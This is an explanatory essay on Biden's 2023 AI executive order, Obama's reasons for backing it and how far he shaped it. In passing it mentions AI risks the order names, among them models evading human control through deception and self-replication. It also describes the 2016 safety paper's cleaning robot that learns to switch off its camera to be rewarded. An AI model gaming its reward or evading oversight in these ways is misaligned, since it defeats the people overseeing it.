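# Barack Obama's support for the 2023 Biden executive order on AI

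## What did the 2023 executive order do, and what had Obama done on AI before it?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to the US government on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence. Barack Obama, president from 2009 to 2017, published a statement backing it the same day. Four days later, Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* that, according to aides, Obama had also helped draft the policy.

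### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or laws passed by Congress. A president cannot use one to appropriate money, create a new crime or give an agency authority over companies that Congress has not granted. A later president can also cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

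These limits appear in the order's official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The closing provisions make the order subject to existing law and "the availability of appropriations", and give nobody a new right to sue the government. The definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House. Biden could only "encourage" those regulators to act, which the order does many times. In his speech before the signing, published as the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), he called the order bold and then added, "We need Congress to act."

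### The duties on companies

Very little of the order bound private companies directly. The main exception rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Biden compared this use of the Act to wartime mobilisation and to the development of COVID vaccines, but what he drew on here was fairly modest: a power to demand information. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from:

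- companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". They had to report their training plans and the security around training, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm;
- anyone acquiring, building or holding a very large computing cluster, who had to report its location and its total computing power.

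The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

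The order used computing power as a stand-in for such abilities until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Developers know in advance how much computing power training will use, but they cannot test a model's abilities before it exists. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to any computing cluster that sat in one data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

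Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the model falls under it. A biological model with 10 billion parameters would cross its own line at about 1.7 trillion tokens. As for the clusters, one that just met the definition would need a million seconds at full theoretical speed, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs use their chips less efficiently and would take longer.

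The red-teaming duty was weaker than it may sound. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance on such tests, and companies were due to start reporting about six months before that deadline. Until the guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The interim wording did not require companies to run the tests, and the reporting provisions did not let the government stop a release because of bad results. These requirements fell short of what Biden described in his speech before signing the order, when he said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them.

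Biden also used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud computing companies. US providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities.

### The instructions to agencies

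Most of the order's 36 pages list tasks for government departments, usually with deadlines. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

The order required NIST to write guidelines for developing generative AI safely and to start work on benchmarks for auditing AI systems' abilities, especially harmful ones. It also required the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. NIST's guidelines were voluntary for companies, except that the red-teaming reports would eventually have to follow them.

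The biological provisions had more leverage. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and AI might help a malicious buyer work out what to request. To address that worry, the order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening purchases and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require researchers, as a condition of funding, to buy only from suppliers who follow the framework. The order placed no direct duty on suppliers, but any who declined to screen would risk losing all their federally funded customers. This is probably the order's best example of a president using federal funding where he lacked the power to regulate.

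To address cyber risks, the order required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and finance, to assess each year how AI might make those systems more vulnerable. The Department of Homeland Security had to work NIST's existing AI risk framework into its safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, and the White House would then coordinate steps towards making parts of those guidelines mandatory. The Defense and Homeland Security departments also had to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

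The order did not require any company to watermark AI-generated content, though Biden told his audience that, thanks to the order, people would be able to tell whether audio or video was real. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing labelling techniques and 180 more to write guidance on them. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to issue guidance on how agencies should label their own official content. If each office had used all its time, the last guidance would have come out in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

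On civil rights, Biden mostly directed agencies to apply existing anti-discrimination law to new tools. The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The housing department had to explain how fair-housing law applies to tenant-screening software, and the Labor Department had to explain how anti-discrimination law applies to federal contractors who use AI in hiring. The order went further on the government's own use of AI, requiring the budget office to set minimum practices for any use that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, notice that AI is in use and a way to reach a human decision-maker.

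The order's provisions for workers consisted of studies and advice. The Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Labor Department had to examine how well federal programmes could support people who lose jobs to AI and publish best practices for employers. The consumer provisions were similar and included a health department task force, a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, and guidance for schools.

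To staff this work, Biden created a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists and told the federal personnel office to consider letting agencies hire them through faster channels. He also directed the Secretary of State to lead work on an international framework for AI risks and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made.

### The voluntary commitments

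Those commitments came in two rounds. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of eight promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, which brought the total to 15 companies. They promised to:

- test their systems before release, using both internal and outside experts;
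- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to know when AI has made a sound or an image;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large social problems such as cancer and climate change.

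The companies faced no legal penalty for breaking these promises. The July text was also narrower than the list suggests. Where it mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

The order made only a small part of the voluntary commitments mandatory. It required developers of models above a computing threshold to tell the government about their red-teaming and how they protected their model weights. Watermarking and public disclosure stayed voluntary.

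### Obama's 2016 work on AI

Obama opens his statement, reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden’s Executive Order*, by recalling that seven years earlier he had asked his chief science adviser to study the part AI could play in the country's future. The adviser was John Holdren, and the study was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). Government staff wrote it after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. It is better evidence of the Obama administration's approach to AI than of Obama's own views, and none of its 23 recommendations had legal force.

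The council was cautious about regulation. Most commenters opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice, and the council advised regulators to start from the rules that already covered a product, such as a car or an aircraft, and ask whether AI required changes to them. It wanted regulators to weigh the risks that AI reduces alongside those it adds, and to look for ways to lower the cost of compliance. It also thought that agencies needed senior technical experts on staff to do this well. Much of the 2023 order follows the same method, with each department applying existing law in its own field, and the order's hiring provisions address the same need for expertise.

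The safety chapter drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the July 2023 round. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which may learn to switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at the same workshop that because AI systems are so opaque, the most effective precaution was to list possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for each. This is close to what the order would call red-teaming. In 2016, though, the council recommended only, on this subject, that AI and safety professionals work together towards a mature field of safety engineering.

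The council explained that a system can discriminate even if its developers are not prejudiced. One of its examples, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, concerns software that learns to spot false names. Invented names are often unique, so the software comes to treat a unique first name as suspicious. People from a small ethnic group may also have first names that appear only once in the data, so the software will wrongly flag them more often. The council recommended that federal agencies demand evidence of fairness and effectiveness before relying on AI for important decisions about individuals. It also discussed biased risk scores in criminal sentencing. The 2023 order also addresses both concerns.

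In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a report on how AI could affect jobs. Its five signatories included Jeffrey Zients, then Obama's chief economic policy aide and by 2023 Biden's chief of staff. The report cited researchers' estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the following decade or two. For comparison, it noted that closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. Its firmer finding was that the threatened jobs were concentrated among lower-paid and less-educated workers, so automation would probably widen inequality. The report recommended investment in AI, better education and training, and a stronger safety net, including wage insurance and improved unemployment benefits. Several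 of these measures would need new laws or funding, which may be why the 2023 order's provisions for workers consist largely of studies and guidance.

The two administrations differed most over the most capable systems. In 2016 the council thought that AI matching humans in every area was at least decades away, and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified: deal with present security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the later ones. Obama took a similar line that autumn in a *Wired* interview quoted by Robohub, saying that most people were worrying about losing their jobs to a machine and not about the "singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own. None of the council's 23 recommendations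 mentions biological weapons or the labelling of AI-generated content. The twelfth was that industry should keep the government informed of its progress, including whether any milestones were close, and the 2023 order made a version of this compulsory for developers above the 10²⁶ line.

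## Why did Obama support the order?

Obama gave his reasons twice on the day Biden signed the order, first in a written statement, which Santa Cruz Works reproduces, and then in an interview a few hours after the ceremony. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, interviewed him for an episode of the podcast *Decoder* released on 7 November 2023. AIPressRoom's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* carries The Verge's edited transcript. The statement is short, and Obama mostly asserts his points in it. Patel challenged several of them, so the interview better shows how Obama reasons.

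### Security

Obama began with the dangers already getting most of the attention. He did not want "anyone with an internet connection" to be able to make a new strain of smallpox, get hold of nuclear codes or attack critical infrastructure. He also wanted to keep AI away from people who would use it for cybercrime and fraud.

He gave no evidence that AI could do these things in 2023, though there was some evidence for chemistry. In an annotated guide to the order from The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, Keegan recalls researchers who were using AI to look for drugs and realised that it could also come up with thousands of new poisons. But they were specialists using specialist software, and someone would still have to make the poisons. The nuclear codes example fits the order least well, because the order's nuclear provisions were about models that help people build weapons,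 which is also the more plausible worry.

The security argument is about later models. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that no existing model had used enough computing power to trigger the order's reporting requirement. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the threshold, and that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months. A Biden official said the White House had set the threshold to exclude current models and probably include the next generation.

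So Obama was backing a precaution that imposed a fairly light burden. Its main weakness was its reliance on computing power, which Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall was a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Scharre said experts did not yet know how to define a dangerous model directly. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists added that companies might design models to stay just under the computing threshold.

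### More common harms

Obama thought it made sense for governments and companies to concentrate on extreme risks. He said he was glad that Biden was also thinking about problems that "could end up being far more common": the erosion of a shared basis of facts, discrimination and bias, and harm to consumers and workers. He did not say how to weigh the severity of the extreme risks against the frequency of the others.

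The order's opening paragraph lists concerns in the opposite sequence, starting with fraud, bias and disinformation, then moving to workers and competition, and ending with national security. This sequence is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, but Obama's office told reporters that he had pressed for attention to issues beyond national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023).

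The evidence for these harms was much better than for the smallpox scenario, because many of them had already happened. Keegan and his colleagues list several:

- Landlords often screen tenants with inaccurate software. Latino applicants are at particular risk of false matches because they tend to have fewer unique surnames.
- A predictive policing company, Geolitica, disproportionately forecast crime in lower-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Its predictions for one New Jersey police department matched a reported crime less than 1 percent of the time.
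- More than 20 public agencies were using AI-powered hiring software of a kind that raises concerns about bias and privacy.

Experts at Northeastern University complained that the order's civil rights section was too narrow because it left out employment and education. This is only partly fair. Biden did order guidance on hiring by federal contractors, though that guidance doesn't cover most employers.

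The order did less to address Obama's concern about the loss of shared facts. He wrote that generative AI "shouldn't accelerate this trend", and the order's main response was guidance on labelling AI content. Axios (2023) reported an analyst's warning that methods for detecting such content did not exist yet and needed more research. Obama told Patel that he did not expect a "blanket rule" on labels to work. He wanted the law to treat a satirical deepfake of a former president differently from one of a 13-year-old girl, and he left open whether responsibility should fall on users, toolmakers or platforms.

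He was even more doubtful about regulating personalised feeds. Patel brought up Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would generate or edit more and more of what people see on Meta's apps, and asked whether government should stop it. Obama said that feeding people what they already believe was bad for democracy, but that he was "skeptical that you can come up with perfect regulations there". He calls himself close to an absolutist on free speech. He hoped instead that people would get bored, and said his two daughters had found that almost every social media app gets dull after a while. That is a weak remedy for a problem he considers so serious, and it means he expects government to do relatively little about one of the common harms he cares about most.

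Obama's thinking on jobs went well beyond the order. He asked Patel what would happen if AI could do 10 percent of existing jobs better than people, and admitted to "a little bit of naiveté" during his presidency about retraining everyone as coders. He wanted a debate about shorter working weeks, health cover for independent contractors, and better pay for work such as nursing and teaching. Four days later, in his *Remarks at the 2023 Democracy Forum* (2023), he added a universal basic income to the options. He credited the order with beginning this conversation, which is roughly accurate because its measures on jobs were studies and best practices.

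### The lesson of social media

Obama supported the order partly because he did not want to repeat with AI what had happened with social media. When social media was growing, he wrote, a small group of people made most of the decisions "with almost no oversight", failed to foresee the harm, and had done much of the damage by the time anyone noticed.

He had made this argument in an April 2022 speech at Stanford University, which Hendrix (2022) published in full in *Transcript*. He said that platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep people engaged and learn as much as possible about them. Inflammatory content holds attention, so systems built for engagement spread it. People outside the companies cannot see how the ranking works, so there had been "practically no democratic oversight" of choices that affect everyone. He proposed inspection, comparing the platforms to a meat-packing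 company that can keep its method for preserving hot dogs secret from the public but has to tell the meat inspector.

Carpenter (2022), in *Barack Obama preaches about Big Tech becoming too powerful. Is anyone listening?*, thought the speech's diagnosis sound but unoriginal and its remedies vague. He also fairly pointed out that the platforms had grown up under Obama's own "feather-light" approach to Silicon Valley. At Stanford, Obama regretted not having seen how vulnerable Americans were to lies and conspiracy theories, which is not the same as regretting how little he had regulated. Still, the failure lends some weight to his later argument, since he had watched the problem grow from the White House. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* describes American lawmakers as also keen to avoid a repeat of social media.

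The comparison is limited because the harm he described at Stanford came from products working as their makers intended, for advertisers, while most of the AI dangers at the top of his statement come from criminals misusing a product or from a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend. But in both cases, a few companies knew things that the public needed to know. The order's reporting duty resembles meat inspection in that companies had to tell the government but could keep their secrets from everyone else. Unlike meat inspection, the reporting duty did not include the power to reject an unsafe product.

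### Alignment and outside checks

Obama raised the problem of alignment unprompted in the interview. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. He told Patel that even the developers of large language models "aren't entirely confident about what these models are doing", and that existing laws and agencies might not cope with this. Companies had admitted to him that their safety testing might not be good enough yet.

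Obama therefore wanted frontier companies, those that build the most capable general-purpose models, to disclose their safety protocols and tests, to prevent "rogue programs" from hacking into the financial system, for example. He also wanted "some independent verification" that the safeguards work. The order met much of his demand for disclosure but little of his demand for independent verification, because its reporting rules did not require anyone outside a company to repeat the tests, a gap Obama did not mention.

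He also treated alignment mostly as a matter of testing. Tests may show that a model misbehaves, but developers would still need to work out how to build one that doesn't, and he said nothing about that harder research problem.

In the statement, Obama named three groups that were "already tackling these questions": the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Upturn, which works on technology and civil rights; and the Alignment Research Center. The Center is a surprising choice alongside two civil rights groups, since Paul Christiano had founded it to work on the theory of alignment. In 2022 it hired Beth Barnes and started a team called ARC Evals to try out independent evaluations of leading models, according to a post quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. By March 2023 the team, later renamed METR, had reported on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

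Obama wanted this kind of outside checking, though ARC Evals had already announced that it would leave the Center and become a separate nonprofit. In 2023, people who worried about discrimination and people who worried about AI escaping human control often saw each other as rivals for attention, but Obama listed both concerns together without choosing between them.

### The charge that the order had no teeth

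Many people who liked the order thought it was too weak. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) noted that it contained no licensing system for the most advanced models, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had embraced the idea. It also didn't ban the riskiest uses or make companies publish details of their training data. In Northeastern University's *Biden's executive order on AI brings awareness to emerging technology*, the computer scientist Usama Fayyad objected that Biden had set no budgets or measures of success for the agencies, which made the order "more like guidelines".

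Fortune (2023) reported the opposite, that the order had "legal teeth". The disagreement is over what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous, which the order does not specify. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall that this was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, believed that the government could use the Defense Production Act to block the model's release or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that even compelling disclosure was a "very aggressive" use of the Act, and that going further "would be a stretch". Blanchard's reading seems safer, because Biden did not claim the power to block a model's release or order its deletion in the text.

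Obama expected this complaint. He told Patel that people would ask "Where's the teeth in this?", and answered that the order was just the start of something that would unfold over the next two to five years. In the statement he asked Congress to look to the order "for opportunities to fund this work". This request directly addresses Fayyad's point about budgets, but it does less to satisfy those who wanted licences or bans, because Obama did not ask Congress for either.

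This reply is mostly a concession to the criticism, with a timetable added. The timetable depended on Congress acting and on later presidents leaving the order in place. Obama had reason to doubt that Congress would act, since he had warned at Stanford that a Congress too polarised to pass anything would probably prevent the progress he wanted. The next president revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

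Obama's statement described the order more carefully than Biden's speech did. He wrote only that developers of the most powerful models would have to "share key information with the government". He was less careful in Chicago, where he praised governments for starting to build a framework that would in some cases slow the rollout of powerful models until they had been tested. The order did not explicitly give anyone the power to slow a rollout.

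### Do big companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Patel asked whether the large AI companies were calling for regulation just to cement their position. Obama granted that people were right to be suspicious, but said that in talking with industry leaders he had found, "for the first time, some genuine humility" about what their models might do. One executive, whom he called sober, had told him that the best comparison for AI was electricity. Obama reasoned that if industry leaders believed this, they had a selfish motive for wanting sensible rules, because a disaster would ruin their business.

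This does not really answer the question, because a company can sincerely fear a disaster and also profit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Obama was also relying on what executives had told him in private. He had faced a similar question earlier at Stanford, where he judged the social media companies "sincere" about limiting hate speech and threats to public safety but said that good faith was not enough.

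The order's content is a better defence than the executives' sincerity. It had no licensing system, the kind of rule most likely to keep newcomers out, and its reporting duty applied only above a threshold that nobody had reached. It also started a pilot of a national research resource to give academics access to computing power. According to Keegan and his colleagues, the task force behind that idea projected that up to 120 research teams a year could train models on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

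Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, called the order "enormously important" in the group's *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group quoted by Common Dreams, worried that tech giants would keep absorbing small innovators unless the government intervened much more. At least some anti-monopoly advocates therefore saw the danger as too little government action.

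### Democracy, rules and innovation

Obama ended his statement by claiming that "democracy and innovation depend on each other". He wrote that freedom of speech and the rule of law make innovation possible, and that protecting them is therefore both smart and right.

Obama weakened this claim himself within the week, when he said in Chicago that China and Russia had shown that capitalism "could function quite nicely under authoritarian and/or corrupt regimes". He also credited China's turn to markets with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. One could still argue more narrowly that the most original work needs free societies, but Obama did not, and without that argument his claim reads more like a hope.

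His argument that good rules help markets is stronger, because he explained how they do so. Shoppers buy food more readily if they trust it not to poison them. Drivers need brakes that work, and people plug in appliances because they expect not to get a shock. At Stanford he had said that people are more likely to use a technology they believe is safe, and that companies innovate to meet the higher standard. He told Patel that sceptics had said airbags would kill the car industry, but that engineers worked out how to fit them and the cost came down.

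Free-market groups criticized the order. In Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), James Czerniawski said that such a broad expansion of oversight "risks hamstringing AI's promise to improve our lives" and accused the White House of copying Europe's "abysmal" technology policy. According to The Washington Times (2023), the trade group NetChoice argued that existing laws already covered many of the concerns and that red tape could help China, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that voluntary guidelines would turn into a "back-door regulatory regime". NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which had signed Biden's voluntary commitments, so the big companies were not united in wanting more regulation.

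Obama's examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks every rule slows progress, but a weaker one to Czerniawski and Thierer. Obama accepted that governments can overregulate, but he picked rules that worked and said nothing specific about ones that failed. Engineers also know what a working brake is and how to test one, whereas the order called for AI tests that nobody had yet designed. Czerniawski probably overstated the order's effect on companies, since so little of it bound them.

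Thierer's worry is harder to dismiss. The order planned steps towards making some infrastructure guidelines mandatory, and Obama answered people who wanted tougher rules by saying that the order was only the start. That answer could not also reassure people who feared tougher rules.

Thierer and Obama were closer on method than this suggests. Thierer wanted government to "wait and see what the problems are" and then deal with them piecemeal and flexibly (quoted in Rascius, 2023, *'Ambitious' plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden*). Obama also wanted flexible rules and expected to revise them as models changed. They disagreed about when to start regulating. Thierer would not treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent", while Obama thought waiting was the mistake governments had made with social media. If AI's harms are slow and reversible, waiting does little damage. The smallpox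 case is the hardest for Thierer because governments may not get a second chance to write the rule.

### Staff and borders

None of this works unless officials can understand what companies tell them, so Obama emphasized hiring. He praised the order's plans to recruit AI specialists quickly and to strengthen the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists he had set up as president. He closed the interview by urging *Decoder* listeners to consider six months to two years of public service.

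This may be his least controversial argument, and the record of an earlier order supports it. Kaushik told Henshall that Trump's 2019 order on AI lacked support from senior officials, so only the health department carried it out properly. Biden's order had that support, but CSIS pointed out that it still left understaffed agencies to do the work. Even Czerniawski welcomed the provisions to bring in more skilled workers from abroad. Obama appealed mainly to people's sense of purpose and did not discuss how government could compete with AI companies' pay.

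His last argument was that standards must cross borders because technology does. He welcomed the order's plans for diplomacy and work with the G7, a group of rich democracies, as well as Vice President Kamala Harris's trip that week to a British summit on AI. He told Patel that AI's spread across borders made it harder to manage than radio or television had been. The statement does not mention China, which NetChoice expected to gain from American rules.

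Obama acknowledged in Chicago that international cooperation on regulation is slow. Businesses can move money and operations to wherever the rules are loosest, and governments then compete to loosen theirs. More than 130 countries had agreed on a minimum corporate tax two years earlier, but he still expected it to be hard to enforce. He called cross-border regulation "not a short-term project" at a time of wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and growing hostility between the United States and China. In the *Decoder* interview, he had said AI was moving faster than its developers had expected.

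## What part did Obama play in making the order?

When Biden signed the order, Obama had been quietly advising the White House on AI for about five months. NBC News reported this on 3 November 2023, and the Washington Examiner and ABC News published their own reports that afternoon. All three relied on people who worked for Obama or Biden. The reports agree that Biden asked for help and that Obama then talked to White House staff and to people in and around the AI industry, but they are much vaguer about what his advice changed.

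### The call and the lunch

According to the Washington Examiner, Obama discussed AI with Biden in 2022, after noticing large breakthroughs in the technology, and Biden urged him to consult with the administration. The next events the Examiner describes are from June 2023, when the two men talked about AI on the phone and then met for lunch.

The call was probably the one on 1 June, when Biden was flying home from a speech at the Air Force Academy. The White House said at the time that the two had discussed that week's votes in Congress on the debt ceiling, "among other topics", according to The Hill's *Biden speaks with Obama on flight home from Air Force commencement*. On 27 June, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Olivia Dalton* (2023), Dalton said that Obama had called to congratulate Biden on the budget deal and that the two had not spoken since.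 The lunch took place the same day, so a different June call before it is unlikely.

The White House said little about the lunch. *Pool Reports of June 27, 2023* (Bush, 2023), the notes that one journalist files for the whole press corps, include a schedule sent at 10:48 that left the lunch out and a one-line announcement of it sent at 11:07. When a reporter asked Dalton whether the lunch was social or had an agenda, she said there was "no specific agenda", called it part of a regular series of meetings, and did not mention AI. In August, newspapers described what seems to have been the same lunch as a conversation about the coming election. According to The Hill's *Obama voiced concerns about Trump's political strength in meeting with Biden*, Obama promised to help Biden win and warned him about Donald Trump's political strengths. Obama's adviser Eric Schultz declined to give details.

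The claim that AI came up at the lunch comes from what officials said in November, after the order was out. The statements from June neither support nor contradict it. Biden and Obama could have discussed several subjects over lunch, and Dalton had said she would not describe their private conversations.

The different starting dates are fairly easy to reconcile. Biden may have made a loose suggestion in 2022 and a firm request in June, and the 151 days from 1 June to the signing fit NBC's "five months". Whichever date is right, Obama was not the only person drawing Biden's attention to AI. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, begins the story of the order in March 2023, when Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what the technology could do. Levy attributes the whole effort to the shock of ChatGPT. A White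 House official told Landers and Barr of ABC that at a lesson in April, Biden saw ChatGPT at work, deepfake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander.

### The people Obama talked to

At Biden's request, Obama joined several conversations with Zients, who ran the White House staff, Zients's deputy Bruce Reed, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's adviser on national security. Some of these were video meetings, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, which summarises NBC's report. Reed oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, so he was probably the most important of the three for this purpose. Obama could have influenced the order through these conversations without drafting any of it.

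Outside the White House, Obama spoke to leaders of AI companies, advocacy groups worried about AI, and academic researchers. He also talked to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was hosting a series of forums on AI for Congress. Those talks probably had little to do with the order, since they were about how Congress should approach AI.

Obama gave a few details of the industry talks in his interview with The Verge. He said he had tried some AI tools "during the course of these conversations and this research". He had also brought up with some of the designers the way they make chatbots seem human, which he thought was sometimes useful and sometimes just "a little pizzazz". He preferred to think of AI as "a tool, not a buddy". So at least some of these conversations went beyond general encouragement to how the products work.

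Aides told NBC, in a passage that Townhall (2023) reproduces, that Biden wanted Obama involved because he shared Biden's views on AI and brought "a certain heft". Both reasons suggest that the White House valued Obama largely as a persuader. They also make it less likely that he changed the policy's direction, because an adviser chosen partly for agreeing with the president will usually encourage him to go further in the same direction.

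### Testing before release

The most specific achievement that aides credit to Obama is helping to lay the groundwork for the voluntary commitments, in which, they told NBC, companies accepted testing of their AI systems before release. The Examiner wrote that he "played a key role in implementing" this agreement. The accounts differ on whether his work came before or after the deal, and neither outlet explained what he did.

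Obama had time to help secure the companies' commitments, but not much. According to Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*, the first seven companies made their commitments on 21 July. That was 50 days after the phone call and 24 days after the lunch.

The White House was also well into this work before the lunch. On 20 June, Boak (2023) reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* that Zients's office was preparing federal actions on AI for the coming weeks, that top officials were meeting about it two or three times a week, and that the administration wanted commitments from companies. Biden had brought technology executives to the White House in May.

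Seven AI developers had already agreed to a form of outside testing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), published on 4 May, announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would let members of the public evaluate their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention. All of them except Hugging Face later joined the voluntary commitments, four in July and two in September. Many AI companies were also doing their own red-teaming by then, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

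Obama may still deserve some credit. The DEF CON exercise covered models that people could already use, and agreeing to outside tests of an unreleased product is a bigger concession, because it lets outsiders see something competitors have not. A call from a former president might well have helped reassure a nervous chief executive. Obama also had until September to persuade the eight companies that joined in the second round. But neither ABC nor the Examiner quoted anyone at a company who said he had changed their mind, which would be the most useful evidence. He most likely made an existing effort somewhat easier.

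### Bias, discrimination and reliable information

According to a senior official in his office, Obama raised issues beyond national security with industry leaders, including bias, discrimination and "information integrity" (people's ability to tell what is true). This account is credible, since he was making the same arguments in public, and the order addresses all of these subjects.

It is much harder to show that they are in the order because of him. The White House had put Americans' "rights and safety" in the title of its May announcement, before the June call. A week before the lunch, Biden met eight experts in San Francisco, among them Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, and Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. Obama was joining a group that already had the president's attention. He may have had more influence with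 the companies, which could ignore a campaigner more easily than a former president.

### Did Obama help draft the order?

ABC made the strongest claim. Landers and Barr wrote that Obama "helped draft" the new AI policy, and their headline applied this to the executive order itself. The Examiner reported that he had worked to "shape" the White House's approach, and NBC reported that he had advised on its strategy. These claims are quite different, because someone can advise on strategy without choosing an order's words, as a drafter does, or even seeing the text.

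The details in ABC's own article fit the weaker claim better. An Obama aide said Obama "assisted" Biden's team with the plan, met with industry leaders, and spoke to researchers to inform the administration's approach. An aide also said he was building on work the administration "had already begun". Nobody in the article describes him writing or editing a provision. The Examiner comes closer to describing joint authorship. It says Obama, Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior advisers spent the summer building a "substantive framework", but not who contributed what.

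Obama had time to comment on a draft. When the first companies made their commitments in July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the administration was developing an executive order. Biden signed it 101 days later.

Three news organisations reported the same thing, but they mostly heard it from the same two offices on the same day, so their reports count for little more than one. Zients is the only official ABC quotes by name on Obama's role. He said Obama's advice had been "critical to our aggressive strategy", which is strong praise but does not identify any advice that the White House took.

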